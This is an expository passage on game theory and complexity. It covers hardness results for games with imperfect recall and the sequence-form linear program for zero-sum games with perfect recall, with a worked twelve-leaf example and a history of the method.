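Each of these players moves only once and so has nothing to forget. The forgetting appears only if we treat them as a single player, as with the teammates in separate rooms. Chu and Halpern also showed that the problem stays NP-complete even if neither player ever considers more than three situations possible. Finding a strategy within a fixed fraction of the best one is also NP-hard.

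*Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, approximating a single forgetful player's best payoff to within any fixed error below 1/8 is NP-hard. This follows from Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average when each clause has three different variables.

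In a game with one player and no chance moves, the player can find an optimal pure strategy in linear time. She goes through the leaves and picks the best one that she can reach without making different choices in the same information set. She can't gain by randomizing unless she can pass through an information set more than once.

Hansen and colleagues proved that, even without chance moves, it is NP-hard to determine whether a single absentminded player has a behavior strategy that reaches a given expected payoff. A player is absentminded if she can reach the same information set more than once in a single play. In their proof, the player generates a random clause through her own moves instead of a chance move.

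Suppose the number of clauses is m = 2ᵏ. The player begins with k pairs of choices between left and right, with all 2k choices in one information set. In each pair, left-right encodes the bit 0 and right-left the bit 1, while two equal choices end the game with payoff 0. If she gets through all k pairs, the k bits select a clause. She then sets its three variables as in Koller and Megiddo's reduction, and gets payoff 1 if she satisfies the clause.

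If she goes left with probability p, she produces a 0 with probability p(1 − p) and a 1 with the same probability. She therefore reaches every clause with probability (p(1 − p))ᵏ, and can't make the clauses she satisfies more likely than the others. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, this probability is at most 1/m². There are m clauses, so her average payoff is at most 1/m, and she gets 1/m only by choosing p = 1/2 and satisfying every clause. With the four clauses above, 1/m is 1/4, but she can average at most 3/16.

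Tewolde and co-authors use the same idea in *Imperfect-Recall Games* to replace chance moves in general. They show that all their hardness results for forgetful players still hold in trees without chance moves if absentmindedness is allowed.

### When the exact answer involves real numbers

NP-hardness is only a lower bound on the difficulty. With behavior strategies, the exact problem may lie outside NP, because the optimal probabilities can be irrational and so can't be written as fractions for a computer to check.

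Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) proved in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* that deciding whether a forgetful player in a one-player game can average a payoff of at least 0 is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ). This is the class of problems that reduce to asking whether some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. It contains NP and lies inside PSPACE.

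They showed this by turning polynomials into games, for example

3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1.

Chance picks one of the polynomial's four terms with equal probability. If it picks the first, the player passes twice through an information set where she goes left with probability x. She gets 12 if she goes left both times and nothing otherwise, which adds 12x²/4 = 3x² to her expected payoff. The other terms work the same way, with payoffs of 20, −32 and −4, so her expected payoff equals the polynomial.

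We can turn a system of quadratic equations Q₁ = 0, Q₂ = 0 and so on into a game whose expected payoff is −(Q₁² + Q₂² + …). We assume that if the system has any solution, it has one with every unknown between 0 and 1. The payoff is never positive and is 0 only when all the equations hold, so the player can average at least 0 exactly when the system has a solution. Deciding whether the player can do so is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a system has a solution, which is ∃ℝ-complete.

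This construction requires absentmindedness because its squared terms arise when the player uses the same probability more than once in a single play. Without absentmindedness, the one-player problem is only NP-complete, because the player has an optimal pure strategy, which she can write down.

With an opponent, exact answers are difficult even without absentmindedness. In the altered bit game, where player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 for one of the two matching pairs, her guarantee was 6 − 4√2. Gimbert and colleagues replace the 2 with any whole number n above 1, and the guarantee becomes

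n(n + 1 − 2√n)/(n − 1)².

Rescaling the payoffs and adding a chance move then gives a game worth exactly −√n to her. If chance chooses with equal probability among several such games and a leaf that pays p, she can guarantee at least 0 exactly when the sum of the square roots is at most p.

A sum of square roots can be extremely close to a whole number, and nobody knows whether the problem of comparing the two is in NP. A proof that determining player 1's exact guarantee is in NP would therefore settle this open question.

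Allowing a small error removes the difficulty with irrational numbers, because the players can round their probabilities to fractions of manageable length. The approximate problem is to distinguish games in which player 1 can reach t from games in which she can't reach even t − ε. The following table covers behavior strategies and is based on results that Tewolde and co-authors collect and prove in *Imperfect-Recall Games*.

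| Question | Exact answer | Small error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Can one forgetful player reach a payoff t? | ∃ℝ-complete | NP-complete |
| Can player 1 guarantee t when both players may forget? | ∃ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does the game have a Nash equilibrium? | ∃ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The class ∃∀ℝ covers questions of the form "are there real numbers x such that, for all real numbers y, a polynomial condition holds?" It is also contained in PSPACE, so even the exact questions can be answered using a polynomial amount of memory.

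The proof for the last row uses the penalty shoot-out, which has no equilibrium. Player 2 can leave at the start for a payoff of 0 or continue, in which case chance sends play to the shoot-out or to some difficult game G with equal probability. If he continues, the players can't be in equilibrium, because the shoot-out has none. An equilibrium therefore requires him to leave, which he is willing to do exactly when player 1 can guarantee at least 0 in G. So deciding whether the whole game has an equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether she can guarantee at least 0 in G.

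### Hardness without forgetting

A game can be hard to solve even when players have perfect recall. Jean Blair, David Mutchler and Michael van Lent proved in 1996 that finding the best pure strategy in such games is NP-hard if the tree has chance moves. Li and colleagues give a short proof using subset sum, the NP-complete problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target.

In an example with the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 10, chance picks one of the numbers, each with probability 1/3. Player 1 sees it and either keeps or rejects it. Player 2 sees neither the number nor her decision, and picks one of two payment rules. Under the first, she gets three times the number if she kept it and nothing if she rejected it. Under the second, she gets 20 minus that amount.

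Let s be the sum of the numbers her plan keeps. She averages s under the first rule and 20 − s under the second, so she guarantees the smaller of the two, which is 10 if s = 10 and less otherwise. No subset of 3, 5 and 6 adds up to 10, so the best pure strategy is to keep 3 and 6, which guarantees 9. For a long list, finding the best plan means solving the subset sum problem.

If she may randomize, she can always keep 3 and 6, and keep 5 with probability 1/5. The average sum is then exactly 10, and her guarantee is also 10.

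Removing the chance moves makes the pure-strategy problem easy as well. Hansen and colleagues found an algorithm that solves it in linear time when player 1 has perfect recall. Once player 1 has fixed a pure strategy, nothing in the game is random, so player 2 can trace the path to his best leaf in advance. What he sees along the way makes no difference, so the algorithm can treat him as if he saw everything.

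It then works up from the leaves. At each of player 2's positions, it takes the smallest value among the branches. At each of player 1's information sets, it finds the worst result of each choice over all the positions in the set, and picks the choice whose worst result is best. In the covered-coin game, with the guesser as the maximizing player, this gives him 0. That is correct for a pure guess, although he could guarantee 1/2 by randomizing.

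For the same reason, a forgetful player 2 doesn't make the pure-strategy problem harder when there are no chance moves. As Li and colleagues point out, he needs to follow only one path, and unless he is absentminded, he never has to make two different choices in the same information set.

Allowing players to randomize makes the problem easier when they have perfect recall and the game has chance moves. It makes the problem harder for an absentminded player who faces neither chance nor an opponent. Finding her best pure strategy takes linear time, but finding her best behavior strategy is NP-hard.

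### Approximation by branch and bound

These results concern the worst case. Chu and Halpern noted that successes with other NP-complete problems gave some reason for hope in practice. One general approach is branch and bound, which divides the possible strategies into regions and discards those that can't contain the best strategy.

In the original bit game, player 1 picks 0 with probability a the first time and b the second, and guarantees the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b). A linear program can't contain these products, but we can replace them with linear upper bounds. Since probabilities are at most 1, ab is at most a and at most b, and (1 − a)(1 − b) is at most 1 − a and at most 1 − b. A linear program with these bounds gives 1/2, so she can guarantee at most 1/2.

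Splitting the strategies into those with a ≤ 1/2 and those with a ≥ 1/2 lowers the upper bound from 1/2 to 1/3. In the first region, ab is also at most b/2, so her guarantee is at most the smaller of b/2 and 1 − b, which can't exceed 1/3. The second region gives the same bound by symmetry. More splits bring the bound closer to the true value of 1/4.

Any strategy gives a lower bound. Tossing two fair coins guarantees 1/4, so the algorithm can drop every region whose upper bound is at most 1/4. It can stop once the gap between the two bounds is small enough. The number of regions can still grow exponentially with the number of information sets.

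*Imperfect-Recall Games* gives a related algorithm for finding approximate equilibria. It repeatedly divides the space of strategies and uses a solver for real-number formulas to determine which part contains an equilibrium. The algorithm takes polynomial time if the total number of choices across all information sets is bounded by a constant. The game tree may still be large, because an absentminded player can face the same few choices many times.

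A player may also settle for a strategy that she can't improve much by changing her choices at only one information set. For a single player who isn't absentminded, an algorithm can find such a strategy in polynomial time as long as the permitted error isn't extremely small. But the strategy may be far worse than the best one, as when teammates are stuck with a poor convention.

### Milder forms of forgetting

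A player has A-loss recall, a less harmful kind of forgetting, if she is never absentminded and everything she forgets can be traced to her own choices. More precisely, for any two positions in the same information set, her histories are either identical or first differ in what she did, not in what she saw. The bit game meets this condition because she forgets only her own first bit, but the formula game does not because she forgets which clause player 2 picked.

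An algorithm can solve a single-player game with A-loss recall in polynomial time by treating the player as if she had perfect recall. This works because some pure plan is optimal, and a player who follows a pure plan can work out from it what she must have done earlier.

A forgetful player who faces an opponent may need to randomize, and then he can't reconstruct his earlier choices from his plan. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) extends Koller and Megiddo's reduction to show that finding a max-min behavior strategy is NP-hard for a player with A-loss recall, even without chance moves and against an opponent with perfect recall. In this reduction, the forgetful player picks the clause himself at the root and later forgets that move. The square-root games of Gimbert and colleagues also have A-loss recall, so finding the exact payoff he can guarantee is at least as hard as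 comparing sums of square roots.

Sometimes the information a player forgets doesn't matter. Gimbert and colleagues detect some such cases in one-player games from the payoff polynomial. They look for a variable x that splits the polynomial into one part multiplied by x, another multiplied by 1 − x, and a remainder without x, where no two parts share a variable. They then try to split each part in the same way. If every split succeeds, the polynomial also describes a game with perfect recall, which is easy to solve. The test takes polynomial time.

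### Teams and the game of bridge

Bridge is played by two teams of two. Partners can't see each other's cards, so each team, treated as a single player, has imperfect recall. Gimbert and colleagues studied players with imperfect recall mainly because of bridge.

The chance degree K measures the role of chance in a game. It is the largest number of leaves that play can reach with positive probability when everyone uses pure strategies. If there is only one player or team, an algorithm can find the best pure strategy in a tree with n positions in time proportional to nᴷ, which is polynomial if K is fixed. With an opposing team, the pure-strategy problem is NP-complete even for K = 1, since the formula game has no chance moves.

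In the model of bridge bidding, K is the number of possible deals. The method is therefore useful for small versions of the game with a few possible hands, but a real pack of cards allows more than 10²⁸ deals.

If teammates can secretly agree on a random plan, the team can use mixed strategies. The bound of 1 − 1/m in the formula game also applies to mixed strategies, so computing what such a team can guarantee is still NP-hard.

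*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) shows that some of this hardness remains in one-player games where all the positions in an information set come after the same number of moves, so that knowing the number of moves made would not help the player tell them apart. Finding the best strategy in such a game is NP-hard even to within a certain constant error.

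The paper also gives a lower bound on the running time. If the exponential-time hypothesis holds, no algorithm runs in time 2^(o(k)) · poly(n), where n is the size of the game, k is a second parameter, and o(k) is any function that grows more slowly than k. After the paper appeared, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so the paper's argument no longer establishes the bound. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis and still hold.

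## Describing a strategy by sequences of moves

As with the row of ten coins, a payoff matrix can be far larger than the game tree, even when both players have perfect recall. In a simpler game, player 2 picks one of k moves, and player 1 sees it and replies "left" or "right". The tree has 2k leaves, but player 1 has 2ᵏ pure strategies. With k = 20, the tree has 40 leaves and the matrix has 1,048,576 rows.

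Some pure strategies differ only at positions that their own earlier moves rule out, so the differences can't affect play. The reduced normal form merges such strategies into one, but this doesn't help in this game, because player 2 might pick any of the k moves and player 1 needs a reply to each.

A behavior strategy needs only k probabilities here, but the expected payoff generally contains products of a player's probabilities, so it isn't linear in them. Farina (2023) lists these as the drawbacks of the two descriptions in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*. The sequence form avoids both drawbacks by treating each product as a single unknown.

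### An example with twelve leaves

The following game is small enough to write out in full. Its tree and payoffs come from von Stengel, but here chance makes the first move instead of player 2.

- Chance picks a, b, c or d, with probabilities 1/5, 2/5, 1/5 and 1/5.
- After a, player 1 chooses L or R. If she chooses L, the game ends. If she chooses R, player 2 chooses p or q, and then player 1 chooses U or V without seeing what he chose.
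- After b or c, player 1 chooses C or D without knowing which of the two it was. After b, the game then ends. After c, player 2 chooses s or t without seeing her choice.
- After d, the game ends immediately.

Player 1 has three information sets, where she chooses between L and R, between U and V, and between C and D. Player 2 has two, where he chooses between p and q and between s and t. Both players have perfect recall. For example, when player 1 chooses between U and V, she doesn't know whether player 2 chose p or q, but her own earlier choice was R in both cases.

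The table lists each leaf and its payoff to player 1. The last column shows each payoff multiplied by the probability of the chance move on the path to that leaf.

| Path | Player 1's choices | Player 2's choices | Chance | Payoff | Chance × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, L | L | none | 1/5 | 5 | 1 |
| a, R, p, U | R, U | p | 1/5 | 10 | 2 |
| a, R, p, V | R, V | p | 1/5 | 15 | 3 |
| a, R, q, U | R, U | q | 1/5 | 20 | 4 |
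| a, R, q, V | R, V | q | 1/5 | −5 | −1 |
| b, C | C | none | 2/5 | 10 | 4 |
| b, D | D | none | 2/5 | 20 | 8 |
| c, C, s | C | s | 1/5 | 20 | 4 |
| c, C, t | C | t | 1/5 | 50 | 10 |
| c, D, s | D | s | 1/5 | 30 | 6 |
| c, D, t | D | t | 1/5 | 15 | 3 |
| d | none | none | 1/5 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose player 1 uses a behavior strategy that chooses R with probability ρ and U with probability u. If player 2 always chooses p, the leaves after a contribute

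(1 − ρ) + 2ρu + 3ρ(1 − u)

to her expected payoff. This expression contains the product ρu, so it can't go into a linear program.

### Sequences and realization weights

A sequence is the list of one player's choices on the path from the root to a position. Player 1 has seven sequences in the example: the empty sequence ∅, L, R, RU, RV, C and D. Player 2 has five: ∅, p, q, s and t. Play can reach p only after R, but player 2's sequence p doesn't include R because R is player 1's choice.

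With perfect recall, each choice is the last item of exactly one sequence, so a player has one sequence for each choice at each information set, plus the empty sequence. That makes 1 + 6 = 7 sequences for player 1 and 1 + 4 = 5 for player 2. A player never has more sequences than the tree has positions, counting the leaves, because each position corresponds to only one sequence for that player.

The realization weight of a sequence is the probability that a player following their strategy makes all the choices in it, when the other moves allow those choices. These weights are the numbers r in the proof of Kuhn's theorem. From now on, x(σ) is the weight of player 1's sequence σ, and y(τ) is the weight of player 2's sequence τ.

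For a behavior strategy, the weight of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its choices. If player 1 tosses a fair coin at each information set, the weights of L, R, C and D are all 1/2, and those of RU and RV are 1/4. For a pure strategy, every weight is 0 or 1. For a mixed strategy, the weight of a sequence is the sum of the probabilities of all the pure strategies that contain its choices.

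Realization weights depend only on a player's own choices, so they aren't the probabilities of events in the game. If player 2 chooses p half the time, y(p) is 1/2, even though he gets to choose only if chance picks a and player 1 chooses R. Player 1's weights for L, R, C and D add up to 2, not 1, because each of her plans contains one choice from the first pair and one from the second.

### The probability of reaching a leaf

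Suppose each player draws a pure strategy before play. The game ends at a particular leaf exactly when player 1's plan contains all her choices on the path, player 2's plan contains all of his, and the chance moves take the right branches. The players draw their plans independently of each other and of chance. If σ and τ are the players' sequences at the leaf, and c is the product of the chance probabilities on the path, play therefore reaches the leaf with probability

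x(σ) · y(τ) · c.

Play reaches the leaf at the end of a, R, q, U with probability x(RU) · y(q) · 1/5. The payoff there is 20, so the leaf contributes 4 · x(RU) · y(q) to player 1's expected payoff.

We can collect these coefficients in a matrix A, with a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's. Each leaf adds its payoff times its chance probability to the entry for its pair of sequences. Several leaves can share a pair if they differ only in chance moves. If no leaf has a given pair, the entry is zero and appears blank in the table.

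| | ∅ | p | q | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **∅** | 1 | | | | |
| **L** | 1 | | | | |
| **R** | | | | | |
| **RU** | | 2 | 4 | | |
| **RV** | | 3 | −1 | | |
| **C** | 4 | | | 4 | 10 |
| **D** | 8 | | | 6 | 3 |

The 7 × 5 matrix has twelve nonzero entries, one for each leaf. Row R is empty because the game never ends right after R, but we still need R for the constraints on the weights of RU and RV.

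Player 1's expected payoff is the sum of x(σ) · A(σ, τ) · y(τ) over all pairs of sequences, or xᵀAy in matrix notation. If we fix player 2's weights, the payoff is linear in player 1's weights. The product ρu no longer appears because we now treat x(RU) as a single unknown.

### Which weights come from a strategy

Player 1 can't choose her seven weights freely. For example, RU can't have a larger weight than R. The following theorem gives the exact conditions. In *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, von Stengel (1999) credits it to Koller and Megiddo and to his own earlier work. For an information set I, σ_I denotes the sequence that leads to it, and σ_I c denotes that sequence followed by the choice c.

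If a player has perfect recall, then the numbers x(σ) are the realization weights of some strategy exactly when they satisfy three conditions:

1. No weight is negative.
2. The empty sequence has weight 1.
3. At every information set I, the weights x(σ_I c), added up over all the choices c, equal x(σ_I).

The third condition works like the flow of water through branching pipes. The amount that reaches an information set must equal the total that leaves it. In the example, player 1's equations are

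x(∅) = 1
x(L) + x(R) = x(∅)
x(RU) + x(RV) = x(R)
x(C) + x(D) = x(∅),

and player 2's are

y(∅) = 1
y(p) + y(q) = y(∅)
y(s) + y(t) = y(∅).

Each player has one equation for the empty sequence and one for each information set.

The weights of any strategy satisfy the conditions. They are probabilities, so they can't be negative. The empty sequence contains no choices, so every plan is consistent with it and its weight is 1. The third condition holds because every plan that contains the choices in σ_I makes exactly one choice at I. Among these plans, the ones that choose c have total probability x(σ_I c), so summing over all choices c at I gives x(σ_I).

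For the converse, we start with numbers that satisfy the conditions and apply the division from the proof of Kuhn's theorem. At an information set I where x(σ_I) is positive, the player makes the choice c with probability

x(σ_I c) / x(σ_I).

By the third condition, these probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply them along a sequence, the intermediate weights cancel as they did in that proof. Because x(∅) is 1, the product equals the sequence's weight.

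If x(σ_I) is zero, the division is impossible. In that case the weights of the continuations are nonnegative and add up to zero, so each weight is zero. The behavior strategy also gives the continuations weight zero, whatever probabilities it uses at I, so the proof still holds.

### Recovering a strategy to play

The same division converts a list of weights into probabilities for each move. Suppose a computer returns x(R) = 3/4, x(RU) = 1/4 and x(RV) = 1/2. Player 1 should then choose R with probability 3/4. When she chooses between U and V, she should choose U with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 and V with probability 2/3.

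If instead x(R) is 0, she never has to choose between U and V. Complete instructions must still include probabilities for that information set, and von Stengel suggests making all the choices there equally likely.

The weights therefore omit some details of a strategy, but none that affect the probability of reaching any leaf. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002) state in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games* that two mixed strategies have the same weights exactly when each position is as likely to be reached under one as under the other, whatever the opponent does.

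The possible lists of weights form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are the player's pure strategies, counting those that differ only at unreachable information sets as one. Player 1's polytope in the example has six corners. It is three-dimensional because the seven weights satisfy four independent equations, so x(R), x(RU) and x(C) determine the other four weights.

### Where the theorem uses perfect recall

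The formula for the probability of reaching a leaf holds whenever the two players draw their plans independently, even if they lack perfect recall. The theorem needs perfect recall because its third condition refers to the one sequence of a player's moves that leads to an information set. If a player forgets, several of her sequences may lead to the same set.

In the formula game used to prove NP-hardness, player 1 names a variable in a clause and forgets the clause before she sets the variable. If the variable z appears in two clauses, she can reach the information set where she sets z by naming it in either clause, so two sequences lead there.

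We could write a separate equation for each of the two, but she could then always set z to true after one clause and always set it to false after the other. The equations would describe a player who remembers the clause, so a linear program built on them would solve a different and much easier game.

### The two matrices compared

In the example, player 1 has 2³ = 8 pure strategies and player 2 has 2² = 4, so the full payoff matrix has 8 rows and 4 columns.

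| | p, s | p, t | q, s | q, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L, U, C** | 10 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| **L, U, D** | 16 | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| **L, V, C** | 10 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| **L, V, D** | 16 | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| **R, U, C** | 11 | 17 | 13 | 19 |
| **R, U, D** | 17 | 14 | 19 | 16 |
| **R, V, C** | 12 | 18 | 8 | 14 |
| **R, V, D** | 18 | 15 | 14 | 11 |

Each entry is a sum of entries in the sequence matrix. If player 1 plays R, U, C and player 2 plays q, t, her sequences ∅, R, RU and C and his sequences ∅, q and t all have weight 1. The matching entries in the sequence matrix are 1, 4, 4 and 10, which add up to 19.

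The rows for L, U, C and L, V, C are identical, as are those for L, U, D and L, V, D, because the choice between U and V doesn't matter after L. The reduced normal form merges each pair and leaves six rows. The same few leaves still recur in different combinations. For instance, the payoff for a, L is part of every entry in the first four rows.

At this size, the payoff matrix has 32 entries and the sequence matrix has 35. But another information set with two choices adds two rows to the sequence matrix and can double the number of rows in the payoff matrix. In Kuhn poker, according to Farina, the reduced payoff matrix is 27 × 64, or 1,728 entries. Each player has only 12 sequences besides the empty one, and the sequence matrix has 30 nonzero entries, one for each leaf.

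Von Stengel and colleagues measured the difference on a family of trees in which every choice has two options and every information set has two positions. Their largest tree has 1,023 positions, including 512 leaves. Player 1 has 65,536 pure strategies even in reduced form, and player 2 has 32,768, so the payoff matrix would have more than two billion entries. Player 1 has only 343 sequences and player 2 only 171, and at most 512 entries of the sequence matrix are nonzero.

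They also timed a method for finding equilibria in games with random payoffs, which didn't have to be zero-sum. On trees with 127 positions, it took slightly under a second on average with either description. On trees with 255 positions, it took 25.4 seconds with the reduced normal form and 6.0 seconds with the sequence form. The reduced normal form required far fewer steps, about 21 instead of 192, because one step can change a whole plan, but each step had to update a much larger table. With 511 positions, the table for the reduced normal form was too big to store, while the sequence form took about 50 seconds.

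### Mixing only a few plans

Realization weights also show that a player never needs to mix many pure strategies, even if she has a huge number to choose from. In the game with k replies, suppose player 1 wants to reply "left" half the time to each of player 2's 20 possible moves. If she tosses a separate coin for each reply, she mixes all 1,048,576 pure strategies. She could instead toss one coin to choose between "always left" and "always right". Each sequence of one reply still has weight 1/2, so player 2 faces the same probabilities.

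In the same way, tossing a fair coin at each information set in the twelve-leaf game amounts to mixing eight pure strategies. Player 1 gets the same weights with just three plans:

- L and C, with probability 1/2;
- R, U and D, with probability 1/4;
- R, V and D, with probability 1/4.

Koller and Megiddo proved the general theorem in 1996. Any mixed strategy can be replaced by one that mixes no more pure strategies than the game tree has leaves. The replacement gives each leaf the same probability as the original, whatever the opponent does.

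We can prove this by writing each pure strategy in the mixture as a row of zeros and ones, with one entry for each leaf. An entry is 1 if the strategy contains all the player's own choices on the path to that leaf, and 0 otherwise. The weights at the leaves are the average of these rows, weighted by the strategies' probabilities.

Suppose the mixture contains more pure strategies than there are leaves. Then there are more rows than entries in each row, so the rows are linearly dependent. We can therefore choose multipliers for the rows, not all zero, so that the multiplied rows add up to a row of zeros. If we change the strategies' probabilities in proportion to these multipliers, the weights at the leaves stay the same.

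We also have to check that the multipliers add up to zero, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. If we fix a choice for the opponent and for chance at every one of their positions, each of the player's pure strategies leads to exactly one of the leaves that these choices allow, so its row contains a single 1 among those leaves. Adding up the weighted rows over those leaves therefore gives the sum of the multipliers, which is zero because the weighted rows cancel at every leaf.

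Some of the multipliers must then be negative. We keep changing the probabilities in the same direction until one of them falls to zero, then drop that pure strategy from the mixture. We can repeat this as long as the mixture has more pure strategies than the tree has leaves.

The proof doesn't use perfect recall, so the theorem also holds for players who forget. But Koller and Megiddo showed that finding a small mixture from the weights alone is NP-hard for such players. Given a behavior strategy, an algorithm can construct such a mixture in polynomial time.

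With perfect recall, the number of leaves is often a loose upper bound on how many plans a player needs to mix. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point of a d-dimensional polytope is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of its corners. Player 1's polytope in the example has three dimensions, so she never needs to mix more than four plans, although the tree has twelve leaves.

### Wilson's algorithm

The economist Robert Wilson had already used small mixtures in 1972, in *Computing Equilibria of Two-Person Games from the Extensive Form*. He modified the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for finding an equilibrium of a game given as a payoff matrix. The algorithm gradually shifts each player's probability between pure strategies, and it normally needs the whole matrix. Wilson observed that the players ordinarily use only a small part of the matrix, so his version stores only the pure strategies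 in use and generates others from the game tree as needed.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop a shift. Suppose the algorithm is changing player 2's probabilities. It must stop when one of them reaches zero, or when some unused pure strategy of player 1 becomes as good as those she is using. The first condition is easy to check, but the second requires checking a possibly exponential number of strategies that the algorithm hasn't written down.

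Von Stengel explains how Wilson's algorithm avoids this difficulty. It first ignores the second condition and makes the shift as large as the first condition allows. It then computes player 1's best reply to the resulting mixture. If this reply does no better than the strategies she is already using, the shift was acceptable. If it does better, the shift was too large, so the algorithm reduces the shift until the new reply is exactly as good as the old ones, then computes a best reply again. It repeats this until no reply does better.

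Finding a best reply is easy for a player with perfect recall. Once player 2's probabilities are fixed, his moves can be treated as chance moves, and player 1 can work backward through her own information sets. Suppose that in the example he tosses a fair coin at each of his two information sets. Then U is worth 2/2 + 4/2 = 3 and V is worth 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, so she should choose U. R is then worth 3 and L is worth 1, so she should choose R. Similarly, C is worth 4 + 4/2 + 10/2 = 11 and D is worth 8 + 6/2 + 3/2 = 12.5, so she should choose D. Adding the 1 from the leaf after d gives her an expected payoff of 3 + 12.5 + 1 = 16.5. The algorithm finds this reply without evaluating her other seven plans.

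Such a method can work because the small-support theorem guarantees that the players always have equivalent mixtures small enough to store. But Wilson's procedure isn't guaranteed to find them, and von Stengel points out that the number of stored strategies could grow during the computation. Koller and Megiddo fixed this by adding equations for the realization weights of the leaves, which keep the mixtures small. The Lemke–Howson algorithm still takes exponentially many steps on some specially constructed games, even zero-sum ones, although this doesn't seem to be typical.

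### Who discovered the sequence form

The sequence form removes the need to handle pure strategies, and several people arrived at the idea independently. The first was Romanovsky (1962), a mathematician at Leningrad State University, in *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*, which the journal received in December 1961. "Complete memory" means perfect recall. Later authors usually spell his name Romanovskii.

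In 1953 Abraham Charnes showed how to solve zero-sum matrix games with additional linear constraints on the players' strategies. Romanovsky turned any zero-sum game tree with perfect recall into a game of this kind, and his construction is equivalent to the sequence form. In 1970 another Soviet author, Yanovskaya, weakened the assumption of perfect recall. Von Stengel reports that English-speaking researchers overlooked both papers until the 1990s, although an English translation of Romanovsky's had appeared in *Soviet Mathematics*.

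Reinhard Selten defined strategies and payoffs in terms of sequences in a 1988 paper on evolutionary stability. He wanted to exploit the linearity of the payoffs, but he wasn't trying to compute anything.

Koller and Megiddo's 1992 polynomial-time algorithm used realization weights for only one of the players. They still described the other by his pure strategies, so their linear program had few unknowns but possibly exponentially many constraints. They solved it with the ellipsoid method, which requires only a way to find a constraint that the current solution violates, if there is one, and not a list of all the constraints. A best-reply computation like Wilson's finds such a constraint quickly.

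Von Stengel's *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (1996) described both players' strategies by sequences and introduced the name "sequence form". With this description, the number of constraints also grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree, so any standard linear programming method can solve the game without a special procedure for finding violated constraints.

Romanovsky therefore has priority for the reduction itself. He couldn't have presented it as a polynomial-time algorithm in 1962, because nobody knew how to solve linear programs in polynomial time until Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method does so. Koller and Megiddo were the first to show that two-person zero-sum games with perfect recall can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but later researchers have built on von Stengel's version. For example, *A Sequence-Form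 Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2025) extends it to games with any number of players. The probability of reaching a leaf is then the product of the chance probability and one weight for each player, so the expected payoff is still linear in each player's own weights when the others' are fixed.

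## The linear program that solves games with perfect recall

An optimal strategy must do well against every reply, so both players' weights are unknown and the payoff contains products of unknowns, such as x(RU)·y(q). We can avoid these products by writing player 1's best reply to a fixed strategy of player 2 as a linear program, replacing that program with its dual, and then letting player 2's weights vary.

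### A best reply as a linear program

Suppose player 2 in the twelve-leaf game tosses a fair coin at each of his two information sets. His weights are then known numbers, and multiplying the payoff matrix A by them gives one number for each of player 1's sequences: 1 for ∅, 1 for L, 0 for R, 3 for RU, 1 for RV, 11 for C and 12.5 for D. Each is the amount that the leaves with that sequence add to her expected payoff if the sequence has weight 1. Her best reply therefore solves the program

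maximize x(∅) + x(L) + 3x(RU) + x(RV) + 11x(C) + 12.5x(D)

over all nonnegative weights that satisfy her four equations. Backward induction has already given the answer, which is to choose R, U and D for an expected payoff of 16.5.

### The dual program

The dual gives the smallest upper bound we can prove on player 1's payoff. It has one unknown for each of her equations: u₀ for x(∅) = 1, and u(LR), u(UV) and u(CD) for her three information sets. It has one constraint for each of her seven sequences.

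| Sequence | Constraint for any y | If player 2 tosses fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | u₀ ≥ 1 + u(LR) + u(CD) | u₀ ≥ 1 + u(LR) + u(CD) |
| L | u(LR) ≥ 1 | u(LR) ≥ 1 |
| R | u(LR) ≥ u(UV) | u(LR) ≥ u(UV) |
| RU | u(UV) ≥ 2y(p) + 4y(q) | u(UV) ≥ 3 |
| RV | u(UV) ≥ 3y(p) − y(q) | u(UV) ≥ 1 |
| C | u(CD) ≥ 4 + 4y(s) + 10y(t) | u(CD) ≥ 11 |
| D | u(CD) ≥ 8 + 6y(s) + 3y(t) | u(CD) ≥ 12.5 |

The left side of each constraint is the unknown for the information set where player 1 makes the last choice in the sequence. The right side is the sequence's payoff at its own leaves, plus the unknowns for any information sets that come directly after it.

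The dual minimizes u₀. To see why u₀ is an upper bound on her payoff, take any weights that satisfy her equations, multiply each constraint by the weight of its sequence, and add up the results. The left side is

u₀x(∅) + u(LR)[x(L) + x(R)] + u(UV)[x(RU) + x(RV)] + u(CD)[x(C) + x(D)],

and the right side is her expected payoff plus

u(LR)x(∅) + u(UV)x(R) + u(CD)x(∅).

Her equations make the last three terms on the left equal to these three, so they cancel. Because x(∅) = 1, the inequality reduces to u₀ ≥ her expected payoff.

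Against fair coins, the smallest values that satisfy the constraints are u(UV) = 3, u(LR) = 3, u(CD) = 12.5 and u₀ = 16.5. Backward induction produces the same values. The bound equals the payoff from playing R, U and D, so both programs' solutions are optimal.

### Letting the other player's weights vary

If we made player 2's weights unknown in the best-reply program, the objective would contain products of his weights and player 1's. The dual doesn't contain player 1's weights, and in the table's middle column player 2's weights are multiplied only by payoffs, so the constraints remain linear when his weights are unknown.

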